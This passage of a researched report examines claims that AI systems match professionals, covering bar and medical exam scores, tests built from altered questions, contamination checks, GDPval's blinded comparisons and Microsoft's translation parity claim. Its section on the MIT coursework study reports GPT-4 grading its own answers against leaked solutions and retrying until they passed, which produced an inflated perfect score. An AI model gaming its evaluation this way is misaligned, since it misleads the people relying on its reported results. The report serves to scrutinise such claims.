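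Neither reason addresses the resitters. The first is hard to reconcile with the draft's footnote, which was about the combined score. GPT-4 also did worse on the written half by Martínez's figures, reaching the 69th percentile even among February candidates, so leaving that half out should raise its percentile rather than lower it. The second reason may have some merit, since a stronger group of candidates would lower GPT-4's percentile. But they offered no estimate of the effect, and it would have to be very large to make up for the 22 percentile points between the February and July charts.

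The complaint about emphasis is fair. The draft of "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" was mainly about the score and the pass, and OpenAI made the percentile famous. The abstract of the final version, published in April 2024, gives the score of 297 and the pass but no percentile.

### Bar exam scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer models do far better on multiple choice. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026) reports results on what appears to be the same practice exam that Katz and colleagues used. ChatGPT 5.2 answered 93.5% of the 200 questions correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 92% and Claude Opus 4.5 88.5%. Descrybe's own product answered all 200 correctly. Because Descrybe ran the test and sells that product, the 100% warrants more caution than its competitors' scores, which it had no reason to inflate.

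With scores this high, the month of the chart almost stops mattering. If Martínez's conversions continue in a straight line, 88.5% is roughly 179 points out of 200, or about the 97th percentile of first-timers. The same thing happens with total scores:

| Total score | February candidates | July candidates | First-timers | First-timers who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90th | 70th | 64th | 48th |
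| 330 | 99th | 96th | 88th | 83rd |
| 360 | above 99th | above 99th | 98th | 97th |

A model that scored 185 on the multiple-choice half and matched GPT-4's 140 on the written half would total 325, which is about the 85th percentile of first-time test takers and the 79th of those who passed. A claim to a higher percentile needs evidence that the model's written answers are better than GPT-4's.

Professors at the University of Maryland graded OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students in spring 2025. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that o3 earned three A+s, while GPT-4-turbo's earlier answers would have earned between B+ and D. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that the professors repeated the test in 2026 with GPT-5.5, which didn't do noticeably better than o3. These were course finals rather than a bar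 exam, but the graders regularly grade such exams, and the comparison group was clear.

*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scorers on multiple-choice legal exams in India. But on three written papers from an Indian exam for advocates, all five graders gave the model a lower total than the human answers. The gap ranged from 9 to 50 points across graders, another sign of how much a written score depends on who marks it.

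Other researchers have used AI models as graders. In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), five models reached the threshold for Taiwan's bar exam, but none reached the higher one for judges and prosecutors. *GPBam* (2026) tested 32 models on 81 cases in German public law, and the median model scored 30.2 out of 100. A score of 100 represents an expert's reference solution, so the median doesn't show how a German law student would have done. Nagl also warns that model graders tend to favour long answers and can be inconsistent between runs.

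Prompting probably matters less than it used to, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to improve. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that GPT-5 got 97.4% on an official LSAT, the American law school admission test, whether the researchers took a single answer or combined five.

Contamination is a bigger worry than it was in 2023. OpenAI checked the bar exam questions for Katz and colleagues and found none of them in GPT-4's training data. The practice exam has been on sale since 2021, and Descrybe concedes that it can't rule out exposure for any of the systems it tested, including its own.

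### Checks for any percentile claim

1. Find the score. Without it, nobody can work out the percentile in a different group.
2. Find the chart or data behind the percentile, with its date and place. If the seller can't name a source, ignore the percentile and use the score.
3. Find out who is in the comparison group, and whether the claim describes them fairly. "Beats 80% of candidates" is not "beats 80% of accountants". On an exam that 40% of candidates fail, the 80th percentile overall is the 67th among those who passed, and if 70% fail it is only the 33rd.
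4. Ask for the result on each part of the exam, especially the part closest to the work the system will do.
5. For written answers, ask whether the graders used the official rubric, trained on sample answers, worked independently and didn't know which answers came from the AI. Then lower the score by as much as graders commonly disagree, and see whether the claim still holds.
6. Ask for the exact model, the prompts and the number of attempts, and whether the questions were available before the model's training ended. If the seller tried several set-ups, ask for the worst result as well as the best.

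## Testing whether exam skill carries over to practice

A buyer who has made all these checks still knows only how well the system answers exam questions. For human candidates, researchers have also studied whether those who score higher go on to do better work. Higher-scoring doctors do slightly better work, but among lawyers the link is hard to find.

### What exams predict for people

In *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (2014), Norcini and colleagues tested whether doctors' exam skill carries over to practice. They studied 60,958 hospital stays in Pennsylvania for heart attack or heart failure. The 2,525 attending doctors had all trained at foreign medical schools and taken the clinical knowledge part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). After adjusting for severity of illness and for differences between doctors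 and hospitals, the researchers found that each extra exam point was associated with 0.2% lower mortality, and an increase of one standard deviation, about 20 points, with 4% lower mortality.

Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, compared doctors' scores on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam with deaths among 150,907 patients. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). About 2.7% of the patients died, so the absolute difference is small, roughly 1.6 deaths per 1,000 patients. The researchers work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which controls the exam data and has an interest in showing that the exam works.

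A Canadian study better shows what a written test misses. In *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues followed 3,424 doctors who had taken a clinical skills exam that included simulated patients. Regulators retained 1.17 more complaints per 100 doctors a year for every two-standard-deviation decrease in communication score (relative risk 1.38), according to Patient Care Online's *MDs with Poor Communication Skills Prime Targets for Patient Complaints*. Wellbery notes in *Tips from Other Journals* that multiple-choice scores correlated with complaints overall, but not with complaints about communication or quality of care.

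Comparable work on the bar exam is scarce. *Putting the Bar to the Test* (Kwon, Gordon and colleagues) combined Nevada bar results with a survey of new lawyers and ratings of their work by supervisors, peers and judges. According to Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam Study Findings* (2023), the link between multiple-choice scores and rated effectiveness was "negligible, although positive", and scores on the written parts were no more closely linked, except for a modest correlation with the judges' ratings. In an older study, *Relationship of Bar Examinations to Performance Tests of Lawyering Skills* (Klein, 1983), 485 bar applicants also took a two-day test of basic legal tasks. The study found that the two tests measured similar but not identical skills.

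The Nevada result doesn't prove that the bar exam is useless. Everyone in the data was licensed, so the study can't show how people who failed the exam would have performed as lawyers. Ratings by colleagues are also a much rougher measure than deaths.

### Why the link may fail for a machine

None of these studies shows that the knowledge tested on the exam is what helps patients. Doctors who learn the drug interactions may also reread the chart before going home, and much of the benefit may come from that habit, which an AI system with the same score may lack.

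If we applied the Pennsylvania result to a model that scored three standard deviations above the average doctor, the estimated odds of death would be 0.94³, or 0.83, times the usual odds, a cut of 17%. But that estimate comes entirely from differences between human doctors, who examined their patients and could be called back at night, so it provides no information about a system that does neither.

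An AI system can do well on an exam and still do poorly at related tasks. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 matched or beat senior orthopaedic trainees on their 2024 exam but fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references, even for correct answers with otherwise sound reasoning. Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 models named the right final diagnosis over 90% of the time when they had all the facts, but did poorly at listing possible diagnoses and working through them. Researchers have separately tested whether patients can get the right answer from a chatbot, in a trial with members of the public.

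### Current scores on medical exams

MedQA, a public question set drawn from the USMLE, is the standard test of licensing exam knowledge. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran fourteen models on MedQA's 1,273 test questions in September 2026. The two best, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, each scored 94.7%, compared with 87% for human experts and a pass mark of 60%. All fourteen passed, including Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which scored 67.5%.

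The testing company Vals AI has stopped running MedQA on new models because scores have levelled off near the top. The best result in Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) is 96.5%, achieved by o1, a model from 2024.

Whether a model reaches "expert level" still depends on the exam. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the best model Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored 83.8%, while experts scored 90%. Some of the remaining errors may reflect flaws in the official answers. Across four question sets, all twelve main models missed the same 107 questions. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 audit these questions, and it judged the official answer to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of them.

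### Changing the questions

One way to probe a high score is to change a question so that the medicine stays the same but the familiar answer disappears. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this in four steps:

1. They sampled 100 MedQA questions.
2. They replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers".
3. A clinician checked that this was now the right choice, which left 68 usable questions.
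4. Six models answered both versions of the 68, with a prompt to reason step by step.

*Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) gives the example of a newborn with an inward-turning foot, a condition that usually resolves on its own. The right answer was "Reassurance". With that option gone, the model had to reject every treatment on the list.

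| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These figures come from the paper's table. The text assigns the drops differently among Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, but only the table matches the counts of correct answers.

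Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, but that seems too strong. The altered version requires a candidate to be confident that every remaining option is wrong, whereas the original only requires her to find the best one. When the question asks for the "most appropriate" next step, the second-best option may look acceptable. No doctors took the altered questions, so nobody knows how far their scores would have dropped.

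Extra difficulty can't fully explain the drop, though. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash got the same score on the original questions, but on the altered versions DeepSeek-R1 got 6 fewer right and Gemini 2.0 Flash got 23 fewer. The two models built for reasoning dropped the least, which suggests that the weakness was partly a limitation of the technology at the time.

Many 2026 models still show the drop. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 model configurations on 2,382 questions with the same replacement, and 21 lost accuracy. Gemma4-31B fell from 82.3% to 65.9%, Qwen3.8-27B from 78.6% to 68.4%, and the medical model Baichuan-M3 from 72.1% to 51.1%. But every model had to answer without reasoning first, which Bedi's results suggest is a serious handicap.

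*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) added "None of the above" as an answer option to 70 cases, and it was the correct answer in 18. GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of those 18, and GPT-6 Sol, with medium reasoning, chose it in none. With only 18 cases, Sol's true rate of choosing it when it is correct could be as high as about 15%, but even that would be low enough to worry about.

*DialToM* (2026) found a better result outside medicine, on a test of forecasting how conversations will develop. When no option was right, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised this 93–99% of the time, depending on the subject, and GPT-5 did so 62–87% of the time. Not every language model therefore has this weakness, but showing that the strongest reasoning models have overcome it in medicine would require testing them on questions like Bedi's.

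Such a test should include questions where "none of the above" is wrong. In the rheumatology cases, a model called Laya chose "none of the above" in 9 of the 18 cases where it was right, the best result, but also in 32 of the 52 where it was wrong. Having some doctors take the altered version would help even more.

Nananukul and Kejriwal made a harsher change by removing the answer options altogether, and the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The two medically specialised models lost the most on the pooled questions, about 40 and 38 points. Clinicians don't get four options to choose from, so the lower figure is arguably a better measure of the skill a clinic needs. However, it probably understates the models' knowledge, because some exam questions, such as one in this set that asks for "the true statement" about a baby tooth, make no sense without their options.

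Testers can also withhold information that the answer depends on. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5 got 37.7% of image-based questions right without seeing the images, compared with about 20% expected from guessing. Its score fell to 20% when the testers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, so the original wrong options had been helping it find the answer.

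Finally, testers can ask the model why each rejected option is wrong. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) did this with four fairly small models on Spain's exam for specialist training. Between 13% and 38% of the correct answers, depending on the model, came with a bad reason for rejecting another option. The models' confidence was about the same for those answers as for the soundly reasoned ones, so a user couldn't have used it to tell them apart.

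### Checking for contamination

A model may also do well because its training data contained the exam. Testing it on altered questions gives only weak evidence of this, since a lower score can come from poor reasoning as well as from lost familiarity.

The cleanest check for contamination uses questions written after the tested model's training data ends. Nananukul and Kejriwal included a set of questions posted since April 2022, and every model scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on it than on MedQA. But nearly all of the models came out in 2025 or 2026 and could have been trained on those questions too, so the set may just be harder. A tester needs human scores on both sets to separate difficulty from novelty. If people find the sets equally hard and the model does much worse on the new one, contamination is a likely reason. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later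 models, which is why Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a test whose questions can be regenerated.

Rewording questions takes less work. The tester changes the wording, the patient's name or the order of the options, keeps the correct answer, and checks whether the score falls. Du and colleagues found that reordering the options moved Gemma4-31B's accuracy by only 0.6 points, although 6.3% of its answers changed. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) treats such changes as a reason not to trust a single accuracy score. Stable accuracy suggests that the model isn't relying on memorised letters ("the answer is C"), but a model that has memorised a case and its diagnosis can still answer correctly after much rewording.

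Nananukul and Kejriwal checked more directly whether models had seen the questions before, by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reproduce the question. The best models managed this for about a quarter of the questions, a high rate for something as specific as a patient's history. Models averaged 88.4% on the questions they could reproduce and 81.0% on the rest. Since the overall average was 82.3%, familiarity probably added only a point or so to the scores. The method can overcount familiar questions, because a capable model can infer a question from distinctive options, and it can undercount them, because a model may have seen a question that it can't reproduce.

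A private question set gives the best protection, but outsiders can't inspect the questions for mistakes or check whether they favour one product. Testing a hosted model also means sending the questions to its developer, so the tester needs an enforceable promise that the developer won't train on them.

### Babylon's chatbot and the MIT coursework

In June 2018 Babylon, a British company already working with the National Health Service, announced that its chatbot had scored 81% on questions for trainee general practitioners. Digital Health News' *Babylon Health says AI abilities ‘on par with human doctors’* (2018) reports that the company compared this with an average pass mark of 72%. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, describes the 72% as the average mark of doctors from 2013 to 2018, which is a very different comparator.

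Comparing the two scores is not valid because the 72% came from the real exam of the Royal College of General Practitioners, while the chatbot's 81% came from the college's revision questions. Babylon called its questions a "representative sample-set". The college replied that the revision material was not necessarily representative of the exam's range or standard, and its vice chair, Martin Marshall, called the claim that the chatbot had beaten the average candidate "dubious".

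Babylon also ran a second test, in which doctors and the chatbot faced the same 100 questions. According to MobiHealthNews, the chatbot scored 80% and seven doctors scored between 64% and 94%. This was the fairer comparison, but the company had devised the questions, and a score of 80% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The result supports a claim that the chatbot scored within the range of seven doctors on Babylon's own cases, which is a much weaker claim than "on par with human doctors".

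The second claim was discredited faster. Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) collected 4,550 questions and solutions from Massachusetts Institute of Technology courses for *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*. They reported that GPT-4, with the right prompting, achieved "a perfect solve rate" on a test set that excluded questions with images. Within days, three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, read through the data and published a critique.

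They found questions that nobody could answer because necessary information was missing. This alone discredited the score, because a result of 100% on a test with unanswerable questions means that something is wrong with the test or the grading.

The students found faults in the prompts and the grading. Some of the worked examples in the prompts were so close to the question being asked that they gave away the answer. GPT-4 also graded its own work against the official solutions, and the system tried another prompt whenever the grade was bad, which leaked the answer key. With the same feedback, someone who knew nothing could get a perfect score on a test of four-option questions by guessing at most four times per question.

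The critique discredited the paper's evidence but did not prove that AI couldn't do the coursework. Models that now solve open problems in mathematics would very likely do well on much of it. In 2023, though, readers could not learn GPT-4's real score from the paper, and iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked* quotes the students as finding "glaring problems" that let ChatGPT cheat.

### What exams are still good for

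Exams cost so little to run that testers have little reason to skip them. Nananukul and Kejriwal spent $60.60 to test twelve models on 3,076 questions, and another $18.85 to repeat most of the questions without the answer options. Every system gets the same questions, and a real exam also comes with a pass mark that the profession has already agreed on.

They are most useful for ruling systems out. A system that gives medical advice without supervision needs the knowledge on a licensing exam, so if it fails, the buyer can stop there. (This doesn't apply to narrow tools. Software that only reads X-rays would fail the USMLE and might still read X-rays very well.)

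Passing is much weaker evidence, and has become weaker as scores have risen. Suppose 10 of 100 systems are fit to advise patients, and all 10 would pass. If only 5 of the other 90 pass, a system that passes has a 10 in 15 chance of being fit, or about 67%. If 80 of them pass, the chance falls to 10 in 90, or about 11%. These numbers are invented, but the second case seems closer to the present, since all fourteen models passed in September 2026.

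Removing the answer options makes the exam harder and can restore some of the difference between models' scores. Each company's larger model beat its smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with the options visible and 13.4 without them. This matters to hospitals that have to keep patient data on their own machines and so often need a small model. The six smaller models scored between 67.5% and 94.0% on MedQA, so a hospital can rule out the weakest for a few dollars and save the expensive tests for the rest.

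## Running a blinded comparison of finished work

Once a system has passed the less expensive tests, a buyer will want a blinded comparison of its finished work with a professional's. A tester can easily bias the comparison by accident, so each step needs care.

OpenAI's GDPval, launched in September 2025, is a good example to follow because its designers published so much detail. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors. The designers released 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the scores they report come from this public set.

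### Sampling real tasks

The safest source of tasks is a log of past work. A firm that wants to test contract drafting can list every agreement it drafted last year and pick 100 at random. If its lawyers choose the agreements instead, they will probably choose ones that are easy to explain to a stranger.

No such log exists for a whole economy, so OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, it chose the occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work. Professionals from those occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on jobs they had done. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, and each task went through at least three human reviews. One task, shown on Patwardhan and colleagues' *GDPval* poster, is to produce an illustrated manual that concierges at a Hawaiian golf club can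 follow when they book guest accommodation.

The task writers estimated that the tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and other experts checked their estimates. A few very long tasks raise that average. For the public set, a table in the 2025 version gives a mean of 9.5 hours and a median of 5. The mix of task lengths matters because models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer.

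Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, since AI's impact is very uneven. That objection is reasonable for people who want to track the most advanced models. But a claim about "professional work" in general needs tasks from many fields, and a claim about lawyers needs lawyers' tasks, of which the public set has five.

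### Commissioning the professional work

The tester then needs professionals to do the same tasks, and should record who they are, what they are paid, how long they get and which tools they use. In GDPval, the expert who wrote a task also supplied the human version. This probably gives the human version a slight advantage, because the expert knows exactly what the task was meant to produce.

The opposite problem, a weak comparator, is more common and more flattering to the AI. For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues randomly drew 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer strangers, and put them to ChatGPT. Three health professionals judged each pair of replies blind. They preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations, and rated 45.1% of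 its replies empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of the doctors'.

The sampling and blinding were sensible, but the doctors were volunteers with no medical records and no relationship with the person asking. Their replies averaged 52 words, while ChatGPT's averaged 211. A doctor who tells a stranger in one line to get an X-ray today may have given perfect advice and still be rated below a reply with four sympathetic paragraphs.

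Length doesn't fully explain the preference for ChatGPT's replies, because Ayers and colleagues found that they also rated higher than the doctors' longest ones. But even those longest replies were written for a forum, and the evaluators didn't check separately for accuracy or invented facts. The study supports the claim that clinicians preferred ChatGPT's replies to those of forum volunteers, but not that ChatGPT answers patients better than their own doctors do. Ayers and colleagues proposed only further research, for example on having chatbots draft replies for doctors to edit. A fairer test would pay doctors for ten minutes per question, ask them to write as they would to their own patients, and give both sides the same word limit.

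### Removing marks of origin

Names, file names and hidden document data are easy to remove, but style is much harder. OpenAI took the models' names out of the file names but didn't alter the style or content of the work, and Patwardhan and colleagues admit that graders may have guessed its origin. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

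The tester can put both versions into the same template and remove self-references. Rewriting everything in a neutral style would hide the author better, but the graders would then be judging the rewriter's work. After the graders give their verdicts, the tester can ask them to guess which version came from the AI. If they are right about half the time, the blinding has probably worked. A rate of 80% is cause for concern, although some graders may have guessed from the quality rather than the style.

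Presentation can also sway a grader who has no idea who the author is. GDPval scores varied a lot with file format. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives these win rates for Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first round:

| Format of the work | Claude Opus 4.1's win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% |
| Excel spreadsheet | 45% |
| PDF | 46% |
| PowerPoint presentation | 48% |

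GPT-5 won 22% of the plain-text comparisons, doing better than Claude. Graders praised Claude's formatting, and plain text has no layout to judge. But the plain-text tasks also tended to come from different occupations and may have been harder for other reasons, so this result doesn't establish that Claude won because its documents looked better.

An experiment with GPT-5 provides better evidence that presentation affects the score. Black squares had appeared in more than half of the model's PDFs. OpenAI told it to check its layouts and avoid wordiness, and had a second copy of GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts. The squares disappeared, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Clients care about layout, so a tester shouldn't ignore it, but it is better to ask graders separately which version is more accurate and which looks better.

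### Recruiting graders and measuring their agreement

Graders should come from the profession in question, because outsiders often can't see what is wrong. GDPval's did, and they gave written reasons for their choices. This is expensive. Each model attempted each public task three times, and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model at over an hour each. (Nine verdicts on one task are also much less informative than verdicts on nine tasks, so the uncertainty depends mainly on the 220.)

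OpenAI measured agreement between graders by scoring each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader preferred the professional's. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so scores of 1 and 0.5 give 50% agreement. Human graders averaged 70.8% agreement.

Agreement of about 71% is not very high, since two graders who flipped coins would agree 50% of the time. If every task has a truly better version, graders who each pick the wrong one 18% of the time would agree about 71% of the time. But some of the disagreement is a matter of taste. Graders may also have different information, as in a Nigerian study where reviewers of medical records disagreed with doctors on site.

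Besides adding noise, grading errors push the result towards an even split, which helps whichever side is worse. Suppose a model's work is better than the professional's on 20% of tasks, and graders pick the wrong side 18% of the time. They will prefer the model's work in 0.20 × 0.82 + 0.80 × 0.18, or about 31% of comparisons. Careless graders can therefore make a poor system look closer to professional level than it is. Taking the majority verdict of three independent graders would cut the error rate from 18% to about 9%, and the model's apparent win rate to about 25%.

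OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe this as only 5% below the rate at which human graders agree with each other. Chance agreement would be 50%, however, so the automated grader's margin over chance is about a quarter smaller than the human graders'. It also agreed less with people when the work came from capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers. It couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some because they required internet access or programming languages other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for experts. A developer could reasonably use it to compare two drafts of a product, but shouldn't base a public claim on it.

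### Reporting wins, ties and losses

Companies usually publish a win-or-tie rate, which is easy to misread. Suppose a model wins 38% of comparisons, ties 10% and loses 52%. It wins only 42% of the comparisons that aren't ties, and the professionals' win-or-tie rate is 62%. But the model's own win-or-tie rate is 48%, which readers could mistake for near parity.

The "50% parity line" in the GDPval poster is too low for a score that counts wins plus ties. At parity, wins equal losses, so if *T*% of comparisons are ties, the win-or-tie rate at parity is (100 + *T*) / 2 percent. That is 55% with 10% ties and 70% with 40% ties. With 40% ties, a model could reach a win-or-tie rate of 50% while winning only 10% of comparisons and losing 50%.

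A reader who has only the win-or-tie rate can calculate the loss rate by subtracting it from 100%. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, the public GDPval leaderboard lists both that rate and the win rate, so anyone can work out the win, tie and loss rates.

Work that loses a comparison may still be usable. OpenAI asked other experts to review tasks on which GPT-5 had lost. They preferred GPT-5's version in about 23% of their ratings, and their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", such as a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. A law firm might accept a system that usually writes duller memos than its staff, but not one that recommends fraud in one memo out of fifty. Testers should therefore rate how serious any errors are, even in work that wins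 or ties, because a well-presented memo can also contain a dangerous mistake.

Checking for such mistakes takes time, which greatly reduces the savings. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than the experts, but an expert took an average of 109 minutes to review a piece of work. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that the expert would redo the whole job whenever GPT-5's version wasn't good enough. Since GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time, a job took about 360 minutes on average, compared with 404 for an expert working alone, so using GPT-5 made the expert only 1.12 times as fast.

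### Microsoft's claim about translation

Machine translation researchers argued about human parity years before GDPval. In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of the machine's translations and those of the professionals. The system met that definition when bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time.

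Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) retested the system's output in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* This time the raters were professional translators, and they judged whole articles as well as single sentences. Some rated adequacy (how faithfully the English conveyed the Chinese), and others rated fluency (how well the English read).

| What raters judged | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
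|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When the professionals judged the adequacy of single sentences, they found no significant difference between the human and machine translations, much as Microsoft had. They rated the human translations higher on adequacy only when they read whole articles. For example, a system may translate a politician's title three different ways in one article, which a reader can't detect by judging each sentence alone.

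The table also shows that a win-or-tie rate would have been misleading. On the fluency of whole articles, the machine won or tied in just over 50% of comparisons, but raters preferred the human version more than twice as often as the machine's.

The choice of raters and source text also mattered. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) had professional translators and non-experts rank translations with the surrounding sentences visible. The professionals agreed with each other more and were better at telling human from machine work, as one would expect if the non-experts made more errors and so narrowed the gap between the human and machine scores.

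Toral and colleagues also pointed out that half of the Chinese test material had been translated from English, so the system was translating it back. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the original language, which made the system's job easier. On text originally written in Chinese, they found evidence that the system had not reached parity. They also found important errors in the human translations, so the system was compared against weaker work than it should have been.

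Microsoft's result was genuine and its system was a real advance, but the result showed only that crowd workers couldn't tell the system's sentences from a professional's by quality, which is a far narrower claim than "human parity". *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), later written by several of the critics, recommends using professional translators as raters, showing them whole documents, rating fluency as well as accuracy, and starting from original texts. GDPval does well by these standards, since people from the occupation judge complete pieces of work.

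### GDPval scores from 2025 to late 2026

In the first round, human experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as better than or as good as the professional's. Claude lost the other 52.4% of comparisons, so it was behind the professionals however many ties there were. The 2025 version of the paper describes the 47.6% as "just over half" of the tasks, which the 2026 conference version corrects to "just under half". The result is more credible because it ranked a competitor's model above all of OpenAI's own.

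Scores have risen far beyond this, but it has become harder to find out who did the grading:

| Date | Score | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1: 47.6% wins or ties | Human experts |
| 2026 conference poster | Top model: roughly 74% wins or ties | Human experts in the method described; not stated separately for this score |
| April 2026 | GPT‑5.5: 84.9% wins or ties; Claude Opus 4.7: 80.3%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 67.3% | Not stated in the table of scores |
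| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5: rating of 1866 | AI judges |

The April figures come from OpenAI. If they are comparable with the first round, GPT‑5.5 lost only 15.1% of comparisons and would be ahead of the professionals unless more than two-thirds were ties, so the problem with ties hardly matters at this level. Who graded the work also matters, because an automated grader biased towards OpenAI's models could raise the score. Contamination is also possible, because the public tasks have been online since September 2025.

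OpenAI has since reported GDPval scores less consistently. Its announcement of GPT‑6 Astra contained no GDPval score, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised "professional outputs that match industry standards" without naming a comparator.

The newest scores on the public tasks come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models with each other rather than with professionals, and converts the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The three are practically level, because each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points and a 10-point lead on the standard Elo scale means winning about 51% of the time.

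These ratings can't be turned into a win rate against professionals. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges makes the comparisons, and the scale is set by fixing one AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. An earlier version, from June 2026, used three AI judges and set human experts' work at about 1000, according to the wiki page systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Even if that is right, the scale has changed since, so a buyer can't work out how far AI is ahead of people by subtracting 1000 from 1866.

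### What GDPval leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their test. It excludes physical work and tasks that depend heavily on unwritten know-how, personal data, a company's own software or communication between people. The model gets one request with the full context and submits one answer, so it can't ask the client what she meant, show her a draft or discover halfway through that she needs something else.

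Working out what the task is can be the hardest part of a job. OpenAI partly tested this by shortening the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out hints such as where to find data in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. It is an older model, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about models in late 2026, but a tester can easily repeat the experiment with a new one.

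Coverage within each job is thin as well. The public set covers 208 of the 1,470 tasks that the paper counts in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, or about 14%. Results also differ a lot between occupations. In the first round, the strongest models came close to the professionals in government, retail and wholesale, while every model did poorly in some other sectors. An average over 44 occupations is therefore very weak evidence of how well a model performs in any one of them, such as accountancy.

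GDPval defends its design mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. Exam-style tests concentrate on difficult reasoning, whereas GDPval's tasks come from real work and often involve spreadsheets, slides or video. A direct test of ability also gives earlier warning than figures on how many businesses use AI or how much it adds to growth, which arrive late because new technologies can take decades to spread. The benchmark starts with the biggest sectors because covering everything wasn't feasible, and more interactive versions are planned. Graders considered 89% of the public tasks well specified by the standards of real work. That is a decent answer to the charge that the requests are unrealistically clear, although experts who have just read a complete brief may forget how long it takes to get one from a client.

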